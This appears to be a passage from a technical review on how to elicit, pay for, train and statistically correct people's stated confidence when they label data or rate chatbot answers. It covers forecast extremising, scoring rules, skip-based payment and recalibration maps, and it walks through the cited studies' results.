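They give two reasons why averages need this. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best estimate is 0.99, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 0.01 but downwards by much more, so errors pull the mean towards 0.5. The median avoids this problem, but the second reason applies to both. A forecaster who knows that she lacks some of the evidence sensibly moves her estimate towards 0.5. If different people lack different pieces of evidence, the group knows more than any one member, but the average still reflects each individual's caution.

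Baron and colleagues tested the correction on forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They used 80 questions, each with two possible answers, and divided the forecasters on each question by how expert they said they were.

| Forecasters | Summary | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
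| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert groups needed more correction, as we would expect if they knew they were missing more information. After correction, they scored better than the more expert groups.

These gains are probably too large, because the researchers chose each a to give the best score on the same questions. They also left out a question they considered misleading, where the mean forecast was on the wrong side of one half. Extremising makes the score worse on such questions. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, is sceptical of extremising partly because choosing a adds a free parameter.

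Satopää and colleagues used only the forecasts to estimate how much people's information overlapped. Their model assumes that people with similar information make similar forecasts and that better-informed people make forecasts further from 50%. They applied it to 123 events forecast by 44 "superforecasters", the top performers from the previous year of a forecasting tournament. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.132, averaging the log-odds gave 0.128, and their model gave 0.123. This gain is smaller, but the test is fairer because the model was not fitted to the outcomes. They add that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because its members are well informed and share what they know.

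*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a simpler method with a single parameter. It outperformed several widely used methods on 69 geopolitical events forecast by more than 1,300 experts.

Extremising assumes that individuals are calibrated or cautious, so these results don't show that overconfident forecasters are better to have. Baron and colleagues warn that individual overconfidence can reduce or reverse the need for extremising. They found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme. The information-overlap model could also go wrong with an overconfident group, because it treats forecasts far from 50% as well informed and would tend to extremise them further.

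Overconfident people exaggerate their forecasts before the forecasts are averaged, whereas extremising corrects the average. Their exaggeration strengthens forecasts on the wrong side of one half as well as those on the right side. Baron and colleagues report that applying their formula to individual forecasts before averaging did worse than applying it to the average. A group's overconfidence can therefore replace extremising only roughly, even when the group is overconfident by the right amount.

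Exaggerated confidence can also move a pooled forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that the forecast should move away from the prior probability, which isn't always towards the nearest end of the scale. For example, two people with independent evidence might each give a 30% probability to an event with a base rate of 10%. Both have found evidence for the event, and combining it correctly gives 62%. Doubling the log-odds of their average would give 16%. The average would also be 16% if each person had exaggerated their own 30% in this way before reporting it.

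If the forecasts don't contain enough information to choose a correction, the system can be designed to collect more from the experts. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that, in the worst case, no rule for combining forecasts can beat following one expert chosen at random, even under natural assumptions. The paper shows that asking the experts structured questions about what they know can make it possible to combine their forecasts optimally.

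### Biases that carry information

A learner that knows the form of someone's bias may be able to use it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied this with a learner that infers simulated people's rewards from their behaviour. It compared people who plan perfectly with people who are, for example, short-sighted, too optimistic, or prone to random mistakes.

In one of their tests, a driver merges into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whether or not she cares a lot about speed, so the learner can infer almost nothing about her preferences from her driving. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges normally if speed matters little to her, but if it matters a lot, she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. The learner had four possible reward functions to choose from, and guessing among them gives a logarithmic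 loss of 1.386. Observing the far-sighted driver reduced the loss only to 1.383, while observing the short-sighted one reduced it to 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions each. With enough data, every bias except distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which it made the person more informative than a perfect planner. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

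They also prove that someone who makes random mistakes can be far more informative than someone who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who always chooses the better answer reveals only which one is better. If another rater chooses it 75% of the time, and the learner knows her rationality coefficient is 1, the learner can infer that the reward gap is 1.10. But estimating that 75% takes many repeated choices, so a single comparison from an error-prone rater is still less informative than one from a rater who never errs.

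All of this requires the learner to model the person correctly. When the learner treated people with other biases as if they only made random mistakes, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that doesn't account for her short-sightedness treats her choice as evidence that the distant reward is not much larger.

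In Chan and colleagues' study, the model of the human didn't have to be exact. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength worked much better than assuming random mistakes. Even confusing one kind of short-sightedness with another worked better than that assumption. This agrees with the more hopeful of Hong and colleagues' two results, that a smaller error in the human model gives a smaller bound on the reward error. However, Chan and colleagues simulated every demonstrator with one bias at a time, and they acknowledge that real people have a mixture.

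Their result doesn't transfer directly to stated confidence. If someone's confidence follows a steadily rising curve, a learner given the curve can recover the calibrated figures but no further information. A distortion can add information only if the report loses some in another way, such as rounding. Suppose annotators report to the nearest 10%. A calibrated annotator reports both 97% and 99.5% as 100%. An underextreme one, at a strength of 0.3, would feel 94% and 99% sure and report 90% and 100%, so a learner given her curve could tell the two cases apart. Her reports are less informative in the middle of the scale, where she reports both 40% and 60% as 50%. A learner without her curve would treat her 90% as calibrated and underrate an answer with a 97% chance of being right.

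### Underconfidence as label smoothing

An annotator who is always right but reports 90% confidence in a two-class task produces the same labels as 20% label smoothing applied to correct hard labels. Label smoothing helps models that would otherwise become overconfident, so her underconfidence might help them too.

Underconfidence can help when data are scarce. Suppose an annotator is always right but reports only 90% confidence in each label. Suppose also that 90% of the cases with a certain appearance are positive, and the training set has five of them. There is a 59% chance that all five are positive. Hard labels would then train the model to be certain, while the annotator's labels would train it to predict 0.90, which is correct. With thousands of such cases, hard labels would average 0.90, but hers would average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is too low.

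The best evidence from human labelling is indirect. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Collins and colleagues, uniform labels and label smoothing improved calibration about as much as people's soft labels did, so softness itself helped those networks. But the researchers did not show that their participants were underconfident or that underconfidence caused the improvement.

In a simulation by de Vries and Thierens, however, underconfident soft labels did harm. Besides the four shapes of miscalibration, they tested a form of noise that moves soft labels towards an equal split between the classes. This is label smoothing with a random factor in its strength. At a strength of 0.3 in a two-class task, it typically turns 0.90 into 0.66. The noise harmed the soft-label ensembles more than the hard-label ones. On data with little uncertainty, the hard-label ensembles matched or slightly outperformed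 the soft-label ones at high noise levels. The two underconfident shapes also harmed the soft-label ensembles.

The two sets of results may differ because the models differed. Neural networks trained mostly on hard labels tend to be overconfident, so softer targets correct them. De Vries and Thierens' ensembles already made cautious predictions and had labels that reflected real uncertainty, so further softening moved their predictions away from the truth. Neither study compared the same model with calibrated and underconfident human labels, so the only support for a benefit from human underconfidence is an analogy with label smoothing.

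Human underconfidence is also an imperfect analogue of label smoothing. A developer can tune the amount of smoothing on held-out data and remove it later, whereas the annotator determines the amount of underconfidence. The hard-easy effect suggests that this underconfidence will be concentrated on easy items, while the same annotator's labels for hard items will be overconfident.

### What the person giving feedback can't see

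A radiologist who reports her confidence usually doesn't know what cut-off the hospital will apply, whether a colleague saw the same evidence, or whether the system will average their reports or multiply their odds. She is also unlikely to know what bias the learner assumes in her reports or how much training data it has. Likewise, participants in the CUB-S tests had no way to tell which of their entries would correct a model's prediction and which would make it worse.

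Chan and colleagues suggest training people to behave irrationally when they give demonstrations, for example by being short-sighted, so that robots can learn more from them. That might work in a system whose developers control both the training and the learner's model. In other systems, asking people to misstate their confidence would be risky, because a later change to the system could make the distortion harmful. Developers can instead collect calibrated reports and then extremise them, smooth them or move a cut-off, and they can stop making these adjustments when the system changes.

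## Asking for confidence so that it comes out better calibrated

A developer who wants calibrated reports first has to decide how to ask for them, because the question format alone can change the answer. Suppose an annotator looks at a blurred photograph and thinks it is 65% likely to show a frog, 30% a bird and 5% a cat, and that it certainly isn't a truck. The table shows how she might answer in each of five formats, and the soft label a project might build from each answer.

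| Format | Her answer | Frog | Bird | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or unsure for each class | Frog yes, bird unsure, the rest no | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| A word | "Probably a frog", coded as 0.7 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A number for the top answer | Frog, 65% | 65% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| A bar to drag for each option | Frog 70, bird 30, the rest untouched | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
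| A forecast of 100 other people's answers | 90 frog, 10 bird | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Pavlovic and colleagues chose the first format over a "select all that apply" list. Survey researchers have found that people tend to tick the first plausible option on such lists and think less about the others. More annotators used the "unsure" button on harder images. On average, 14% used it at least once on an MNIST image, compared with 42% on a synthetic one. But "unsure" covers everything from slight suspicion to near-certainty, and the number of clicks grows with the number of classes. Ten digits need ten clicks per image, and the bird attributes in CUB would need about 300.

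Pavlovic and colleagues support their decision to avoid numbers with the example that people put overly narrow ranges around estimates. This is weak evidence against asking people for the probability of a label.

Words such as "moderately sure" are quick to choose, but people interpret them differently, and the developer has to turn them into numbers. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) still prefer a few verbal levels to exact probabilities, because people seem to judge their own beliefs only coarsely. More levels would give more information but also more noise.

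Asking for a number avoids having to translate words into numbers, but people also use numerical scales differently. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 328 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to result from another. They saw a guide that suggested how to divide up the scale, and they started with five examples that included feedback. With a single number, the developer still has to guess where the remaining probability belongs, so *Don’t waste a single annotation* lets annotators add the label they think is second most likely.

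Bars can record the whole distribution, but people have to adjust a separate bar for each option. In CUB-S, options that participants didn't adjust were recorded as zero, and many participants rounded likely options up to 100.

Collins and colleagues used the 100-worker question for CIFAR-10S because earlier research had found that a third-person view encourages more representative responses. A forecast of other people's answers may be what a project needs when it asks whether a comment is rude, but it can hide the annotator's own doubt when the question has a right answer. Suppose an annotator is only 65% sure that a blurred image shows a frog, but thinks that everyone else sees the same blur and will pick the likeliest class. She should then predict nearly 100 votes for "frog".

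Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, compared several question formats for estimating how a crowd's answers divide. The most efficient was to ask workers to tick every class that others would have chosen. This reached the same performance as asking workers for a single answer of their own, in 21.4% less human time. Finer-grained answers took longer and sometimes gave worse results. Another format might be better for estimating one person's chance of being right, which was not the study's aim.

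### Paying for honest confidence

People may also misreport their confidence if it pays them to. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which they expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. The Brier score can serve as one if a project subtracts it from people's pay. If someone believes that her answer has a probability p of being right, and she reports r, her expected penalty is

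$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p, so she does best by reporting her belief.

A linear penalty, which charges her the distance between her report and the outcome, sounds just as reasonable. Its expected value is

$$p(1-r)+(1-p)r=p+(1-2p)r$$

When p is above one half, this keeps falling as r rises. For someone who believes 70%, the two rules give these expected penalties:

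| Reported confidence | Brier penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the linear rule, a worker who is 70% sure of her answer does best by claiming to be certain. Under the Brier rule, she does best by reporting 70%, but the incentive is weak. If a full penalty of 1 costs her ten cents, reporting 90% instead of 70% costs her less than half a cent on average, which a worker in a hurry may ignore.

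A proper scoring rule also can't correct an honest misjudgment of one's own accuracy. Someone who feels 95% sure but is right 75% of the time will expect to score best by reporting 95%. She loses an average of 0.04 per answer compared with reporting 75%, but she has no reason to change unless she sees her results.

### Paying people to skip

Shah and Zhou designed a payment that encourages workers to answer a question when their confidence is above a threshold, T, and skip it otherwise. The requester chooses T and mixes in some "gold standard" questions, whose answers she already knows. The payment is proportional to the product of the worker's scores on the gold questions: 1/T for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer. In their example, with three gold questions and a threshold of 50%, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, up to 80 cents, but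 a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

Answering with confidence p multiplies her expected pay by p/T, so she should answer only if p is above T. On a question with two options, nobody's best guess falls below 50%, so T has to be higher than that. With T at 75%, the reward would start at about 34 cents, and each right answer would increase it by a third. Someone who is 90% sure should then answer, because that multiplies her expected pay by 1.2, but if she is only 65% sure she should skip the question, because answering would multiply it by 0.87.

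Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only payment scheme that gives workers this incentive and pays the minimum to anyone who is wrong on every gold question she attempts. It also pays little to workers who guess at random. In the 80-cent example, a worker who guesses on two-option questions would earn 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under a scheme that adds up a payment for each question.

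They tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, with nine tasks that included labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per right answer and could not skip questions, 35 used the skip scheme, and 35 used a version with several confidence levels. The last two groups made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost.

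Some of that reduction is automatic, because people skip the questions they are most likely to get wrong. Majority votes give a fairer comparison because the project still needs an answer to every question. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes among 3 to 11 workers usually had fewer errors under the skip scheme, often at most half as many.

Shah and Zhou call these results preliminary, and they didn't expect workers to understand the payment fully after a few short tasks. The skip button may have caused much of the effect. No group had the button without the new payment, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

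Overconfidence weakens the scheme because workers compare the threshold with how sure they feel. If the threshold T is 75%, a worker who feels 90% sure but is right 65% of the time will answer, which lowers her pay and the quality of the labels. Shah and Zhou found in simulations that skipping still helped when confidence differed randomly from accuracy, but they didn't simulate workers who are consistently overconfident.

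Skipping can also distort soft labels. If people label hard items only when they feel sure, the average label will make those items look easier than the whole group found them.

### Sliders and lotteries for audio labels

In *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of collecting labels. Each of 300 workers listened to twenty ten-second recordings and said whether they could hear a jackhammer. Half the recordings contained one, always mixed with similar sounds from drilling or an idling engine.

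One group of 100 gave only a yes or no. Another group also rated their confidence from 50% to 100% on a slider. For each recording, the third group chose five times between a lottery and a bonus for having the right answer. The lottery's chance of winning rose from 50% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, and the computer picked one of the five choices at random to determine the payment.

The lotteries give people a reason to be honest. Suppose a worker is 68% sure of her answer. She should rely on it over the 50% and 60% lotteries, but take any lottery of 70% or more. This gives her an average chance of about 75% of winning the bonus, compared with 68% if she always relied on her answer as though she were certain. The prize is the same either way, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter. The researchers would record her confidence as 65%, halfway between the 60% and 70% lotteries, where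 she switched.

Workers in both confidence groups gave more accurate yes-or-no answers than those who didn't report their confidence. They could change their answer while reporting their confidence, so the extra step may have led them to reconsider, but the researchers didn't log the changes.

The slider gave slightly better soft labels than the lotteries when each label came from a single worker, but the difference could be due to chance. The lotteries gave better soft labels when the researchers averaged the answers of more workers. The researchers' measure depends only on how well the labels rank the recordings, so the experiment doesn't show which method produced better calibrated confidence.

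The median worker took 6.5 minutes when not asked for confidence, 7.2 minutes with lotteries and 7.7 minutes with the slider. The lotteries added about two seconds per recording. These times are uncertain because the researchers had to measure the two confidence methods later, with only 20 new workers each. The lottery group had the lowest mean time of the three.

### Training people before they start

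Scoring rules and lotteries encourage people to report what they believe, but those beliefs may still be miscalibrated. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways of changing the beliefs themselves. Their 241 participants predicted people's incomes, the same task Li and colleagues used. After ten practice predictions, the participants made twenty more without help from a model and rated their confidence in each.

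| Group | People | What they did | Accuracy compared with Control | ECE compared with Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 57 | Before rating their confidence, named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they were wrong | Higher | Lower |
| Bet | 67 | Before rating their confidence, bet up to ten coins on their answer | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feedback | 55 | Before the main task, made twenty extra predictions and saw the right answers and their own calibration | Higher | Lower |
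| Control | 62 | Made their predictions and rated their confidence | | |

Ma and colleagues suggest that Bet didn't improve calibration because the coins weren't worth enough, at 200 to the dollar. The design of the bets may be another reason. Someone who bets b coins wins b if she is right and loses b if she is wrong, so her expected gain is b(2p − 1), where p is the probability that she is right. If she thinks she is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, she maximizes her expected gain by betting all ten coins. The best bet is therefore the same for someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 95% sure, so thinking about the bet may not help either of them judge their confidence.

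Feedback worked, although part of it was questionable. After each extra prediction, participants learned whether their confidence had been too high, too low or a match for that one answer. A right answer given with low confidence counted as underconfident. But a calibrated person is right on six out of ten answers given at 60%, so this feedback could push her towards more extreme reports. Participants also saw a chart of their accuracy at different levels of confidence, which is a sounder guide, but the study can't show which part helped.

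It's also unclear how much participants learned about themselves. In a group that is overconfident, better accuracy lowers ECE even if nobody's confidence changes. The Feedback group had seen the answers to twenty more cases and may simply have become better at predicting income. Better accuracy can't easily explain every result, though, because Bet also raised accuracy without significantly improving calibration.

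Individual ECE scores are also noisy with so few answers. A perfectly calibrated person whose twenty answers fell evenly into five confidence bins between 50% and 100% would still have an ECE of about 0.16 on average. Comparing groups of people, as Ma and colleagues did, reduces this noise.

The Control group was the worst calibrated, yet its participants rated their own confidence as more appropriate than participants in the Think and Feedback groups rated theirs. A project therefore can't rely on people to say whether they need training. The Think condition was more mentally demanding than the others, and participants tended to like it less. Bet and Feedback were no more unpleasant than Control.

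### Effects on reliance on AI advice

Ma and colleagues ran two further experiments in which people made a prediction, saw an AI model's answer and then gave a final decision. The 94 people in the first experiment received no training. Those with a higher ECE made more mistakes both when the model was right (correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Skill may explain part of this, as with the similar correlation that Li and colleagues found. Showing people the model's confidence improved neither their calibration nor their accuracy.

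In the other experiment, 57 people received the Feedback training and 60 did not. The model was right 75% of the time, and everyone saw its confidence. Trained participants were better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the model, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence. They made fewer mistakes when the model was right, but not significantly fewer when it was wrong.

The trained group's final decisions were more accurate than the untrained group's and the model's alone. But the trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the model's advice, which didn't significantly improve its accuracy. When participants had first disagreed with the model, the trained group was also not significantly more accurate than the untrained group. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better unaided predictions rather than better use of advice.

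Training made people's decisions worse when the model was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Such cases are common even with a calibrated model. Ma and colleagues chose ten cases where the model's confidence averaged 60% and it was right on six, and ten where its confidence averaged 90% and it was right on nine. The model was therefore right with low confidence on six of the twenty cases and wrong with high confidence on one, for a total of seven.

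Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied the related idea of moving people's confidence to a chosen level. From experiments with 121 people, they estimate that this could improve the performance of human-AI teams by nearly 50%, which is an upper bound. A working system would also have to determine when to intervene, and the simple models they trained to predict people's self-confidence were right 67% of the time.

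### Training, or more annotators?

Feedback and scoring rules both need questions with known answers, which projects often lack. When known answers exist, they may come from unusually easy cases, such as scans on which every expert agrees. Given the hard-easy effect, people who learn to trust their judgment on those cases may be overconfident on harder ones.

The benefits of training may also fade or fail to carry over to other work. Ma and colleagues tested people right after the feedback, on the same kind of prediction. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over only partly to other tasks. A hospital that changes its scanner may therefore need to retrain its radiologists.

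The extra work of training people with feedback matters less the more items they label. Twenty training cases double the work of someone who labels twenty items, but add only 1% for someone who labels 2,000. Feedback is therefore better suited to a radiologist who will use a system for years than to a crowd worker who visits once. Thinking of reasons why an answer might be wrong takes time on every item, so Ma and colleagues consider it unsuitable for quick decisions.

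A project could instead spend the money on more annotators. This won't remove a bias they share, but if the project needs only the most likely class, extra votes may help more than better calibrated confidence. Méndez Méndez and colleagues note that the differences between formats in the study by Chung and colleagues became insignificant as the number of annotators grew.

Méndez Méndez and colleagues estimate that asking audio annotators for their confidence improved their yes-or-no labels as much as adding another annotator per recording, while taking about 10% more time instead of 100%. They propose collecting yes-or-no labels first and asking for probabilities only where annotators disagree. That would save time, but it would miss recordings on which everyone gives the same answer and is unsure of it.

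## Correcting stated confidence inside the model

People's stated confidence can remain consistently biased even with good questions and training. Developers who know what the bias looks like can correct the stated values after collecting them, using a recalibration map that converts stated confidence into an estimate of the true chance of being right.

### Fitting a recalibration map

A simple recalibration map is a straight line on the scale of log-odds. If s is the stated probability and q is the corrected one, then

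$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Developers fit a and b on items with known answers, choosing the values that minimize logarithmic loss. With two classes, temperature scaling is the same map with a fixed at 0 and b equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

For a radiologist who is right on 75% of the answers she gives with 95% confidence, the map has to turn ln 19, the log-odds of 95%, into ln 3, the log-odds of 75%. If a is 0, b is ln 3/ln 19, or about 0.37. The same map turns her 99% into about 85% and her 80% into about 63%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The correction at 95% comes directly from her record, but the others assume that she exaggerates by the same factor at every confidence level, so developers should check them against answers she gave at other levels.

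A value of b below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, which corrects overextremity. A negative value of a lowers all probabilities, which corrects overprediction. For example, at a strength of 0.3, the overpredicting annotators in the distortion formula state 0.46, 0.80 and 0.96 when the true probabilities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. With a = −1 and b = 0.65, the map converts these stated probabilities to 0.25, 0.48 and 0.75.

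Claims of certainty need separate treatment because their log-odds are infinite. Developers can replace 100% with a slightly lower number, but the result depends on which one they pick. With b at 0.37, a claim recorded as 99% becomes 85%, and one recorded as 99.9% becomes 93%. It's safer to treat "100%" as its own category and use the share of those answers that are right as the corrected confidence.

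The items with known answers should also be about as hard as the rest, because of the hard-easy effect. A map fitted on only the easy profiles in Oskamp's study would have raised confidence, when confidence across all the profiles needed lowering.

### People with few checked answers

A separate map for each annotator can correct more than a shared one, but most annotators have too few checked answers to estimate theirs reliably. A common solution is shrinkage, which moves each annotator's estimate part of the way towards the group's.

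Suppose a radiologist has marked 20 checked answers as "sure" and 15 of them were right. Her own record suggests 75%, but across the whole group 85% of "sure" answers are right. If the group's rate gets the weight of 20 answers, her estimate is

$$\frac{15+20\times 0.85}{20+20}=80\%$$

The estimate would be 83% if she had 3 right out of 4 and 76% if she had 150 right out of 200, because her own record counts for more as it grows.

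The right weight for the group depends on how much people's true rates differ. A weight of 20 answers is right when those rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 4 points, the right weight would be about 79 answers, and the radiologist's estimate would be 83%.

Developers can't observe true rates, but they can estimate how much those rates vary by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the observed rates. When everyone has 20 checked answers and a true rate of 85%, luck alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the observed standard deviation is 11 points, the standard deviation of the true rates is about √(11² − 8²), or 7.5 points.

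### Shrinkage for people who rate chatbots

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to people who rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some raters give higher scores than others in general, and some use a wider range of the scale. A shared reward model first gives each answer a score r, and the method then fits a line for each rater j:

$$\text{rating}=\alpha_j r+\beta_j$$

The slope α shows how strongly the rater's scores respond to the reward model's, and the offset β shows how high they are in general. The method shrinks both towards the group average. A rater's own estimate gets the weight

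$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. In the example of the radiologist the two were about equal, so her record and the group's each got half the weight. The reward model itself needs no retraining.

Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, who each gave between 6 and 144 ratings. The error below is the root mean squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, measured on ratings held out from the method.

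| Correction | Error | Compared with one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Most of the gain came from fitting a separate line for each rater, and shrinkage added about 1.6 percentage points. Correcting only the offsets gave a gain of 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slopes, so the method mainly corrected for some raters giving higher ratings than others. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the full method reduced the error by 9.66%, but correcting only the offsets or only the slopes increased it.

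The method needs at least five ratings from a person. With about three, it did worse than a single line for everyone. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about twenty ratings to do as well as the single line. Predictions also became worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage pulls estimates for unusual people with few ratings towards the average, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters where their views matter to a policy. Grouping people by age, region or education instead would not help much. Of six such characteristics, only gender had a clear relationship with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

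On a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%, while a rival method that sorts people into learned types reached 8.13%. The method also assumes that ratings are roughly continuous. For MultiPref, a dataset of preferences on a five-point scale, a formula based on this assumption predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%.

A rising line can't change which of two answers the system expects a given person to prefer, so the system predicted 68.34% of preferences correctly with or without shrinkage. The correction can still matter when developers train on several people's ratings together, because a 70 from a strict rater may mean more than an 80 from a generous one. When Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel the preference pairs and trained a new language model on them, accuracy on pairs from new users rose by about 13 percentage points for one model,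 averaged over seven runs.

These experiments concern how people use a rating scale, not how sure they say they are. They compare predictions with the same person's other ratings, so they can't show whether those ratings were right. The shrinkage formula would work equally well for a and b in a map of stated confidence, but using it there would require items with known answers.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

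When no answers are known, developers can use the pattern of agreement among annotators. In 1979 the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as the truth and estimate each annotator's confusion matrix from them.
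2. Use those matrices to recalculate the probability of each label on each item.

The guesses in the first step are probabilities, so an item that is 80% likely to be "yes" counts as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no". The process stops when the numbers barely change from one round to the next.

Suppose one annotator is 90% accurate, two others are 60% accurate, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The first answers "yes" and the other two answer "no". The majority vote is "no", but the odds of "yes" are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, a probability of 80%.

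Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores*, extended this method to include confidence. Each worker answers yes or no and reports high or low confidence. The probability of "yes" then becomes

$$P(\text{yes})\;\propto\;p\prod_j P(\text{answer}_j\mid \text{yes})\;P(\text{confidence}_j\mid \text{answer}_j,\text{yes})$$

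where p is the probability of "yes" before seeing the workers' answers. The last factor is new. For each combination of true label and answer, the method estimates how often a worker reports high confidence. It can estimate these rates for each worker separately or use one set for everybody.

The following hypothetical workers are all right 75% of the time, but report high confidence at different rates:

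| Worker | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | Chance of being right at high confidence | Chance of being right at low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 20% | 92% | 43% |
| E | 95% | 70% | 80% | 33% |
| F | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |

Worker E is usually confident even when wrong, so her high confidence is weak evidence that an answer is right. But on the rare occasions when she admits doubt, two-thirds of her answers are wrong, so on a yes-or-no question the system should choose the opposite answer. For worker F, the method learns to give confidence no weight.

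Oyama and colleagues showed 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the same ten photographs of birds. For each photograph, the workers chose between two names and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers' average confidence had a correlation of 0.455 with their accuracy, but many were clearly overconfident or underconfident.

The researchers then divided the workers into groups of 5, 10, 20 or 50 and combined the answers within each group. With 5 or 10 workers, both versions of the confidence model were more accurate than majority voting or the original method, and with 5 workers the version with separate rates was clearly the best. With 50 workers, majority voting did just as well. The test used only ten photographs, so a few unusual birds could have affected the ranking.

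In a second experiment, 42 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site answered 120 general-knowledge questions, and each question received ten answers. Majority voting again matched the confidence models when it used all the answers. With half the workers, the model with one set of rates for everyone performed best, followed by the model with separate rates. Oyama and colleagues suggest that separate rates helped less because workers' average confidence varied less than in the bird task.

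The way the researchers converted confidence to "high" or "low" may also help explain why one set of rates worked so well. They split each worker's reports at that worker's own median, so a worker who reports between 90% and 100% and one who reports between 50% and 60% both end up with about half of their answers marked "high". This removes most differences in average confidence before the data reach the model.

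### Using agreement to correct confidence

*Don’t waste a single annotation* corrects each annotator's confidence in two steps before building soft labels. With C classes and a stated confidence of c, the first step gives

$$u=\frac{c}{c+(C-1)(1-c)}$$

The second step multiplies the odds of u by a ratio based on the annotator's agreement with others:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{u}{1-u}\times\frac{\text{share of items where she chose the label, when someone else did}}{\text{share of items where she chose it, when nobody else did}}$$

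For a label with 90% confidence and four classes, u is 75%. If an annotator chooses this label on 80% of the items where someone else chose it and on 10% of the items where nobody else did, the odds rise from 3 to 24, and her corrected confidence is 96%. An annotator with rates of 50% and 25% has a corrected confidence of 86%. When there are fewer than three items to count, the method uses the confidence from before the agreement step.

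The first step is hard to justify for annotators who already allow for the number of options when stating their confidence. It has no effect with two classes, but with ten it turns a stated 90% into 50%, even if the annotator is perfectly calibrated. The second step may or may not undo this reduction.

The method had mixed results. The researchers measured macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections and counts all classes equally. On 3,221 tweets with four attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination, the correction raised the score from 74.5 to 75.2 and lowered ECE from 0.106 to 0.099. On 1,480 fact-checks with ten topics, it lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4 and raised ECE from 0.096 to 0.118. The researchers attribute the decline on the fact-checks to the larger number of options and the smaller overlap between annotators. The formula's treatment of ten classes could be another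 reason.

Differences this small are uncertain because the scores varied a lot between test samples. The test sets also contained only items that annotators had labelled with high confidence, and when several annotators had labelled the same item, it was included only if they agreed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the correction makes labels better calibrated on difficult items.

Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, use agreement to weight annotators instead of changing their confidence. Their framework, EffiARA, gives each annotator the reliability score

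$$\text{reliability}=\lambda\times\text{agreement with herself}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{agreement with others}$$

The annotator labels some items again after two weeks so that the researchers can measure how often she agrees with herself. They scale the scores to average 1, then use them to weight each item in the training loss and to average the soft labels of two annotators who saw the same item.

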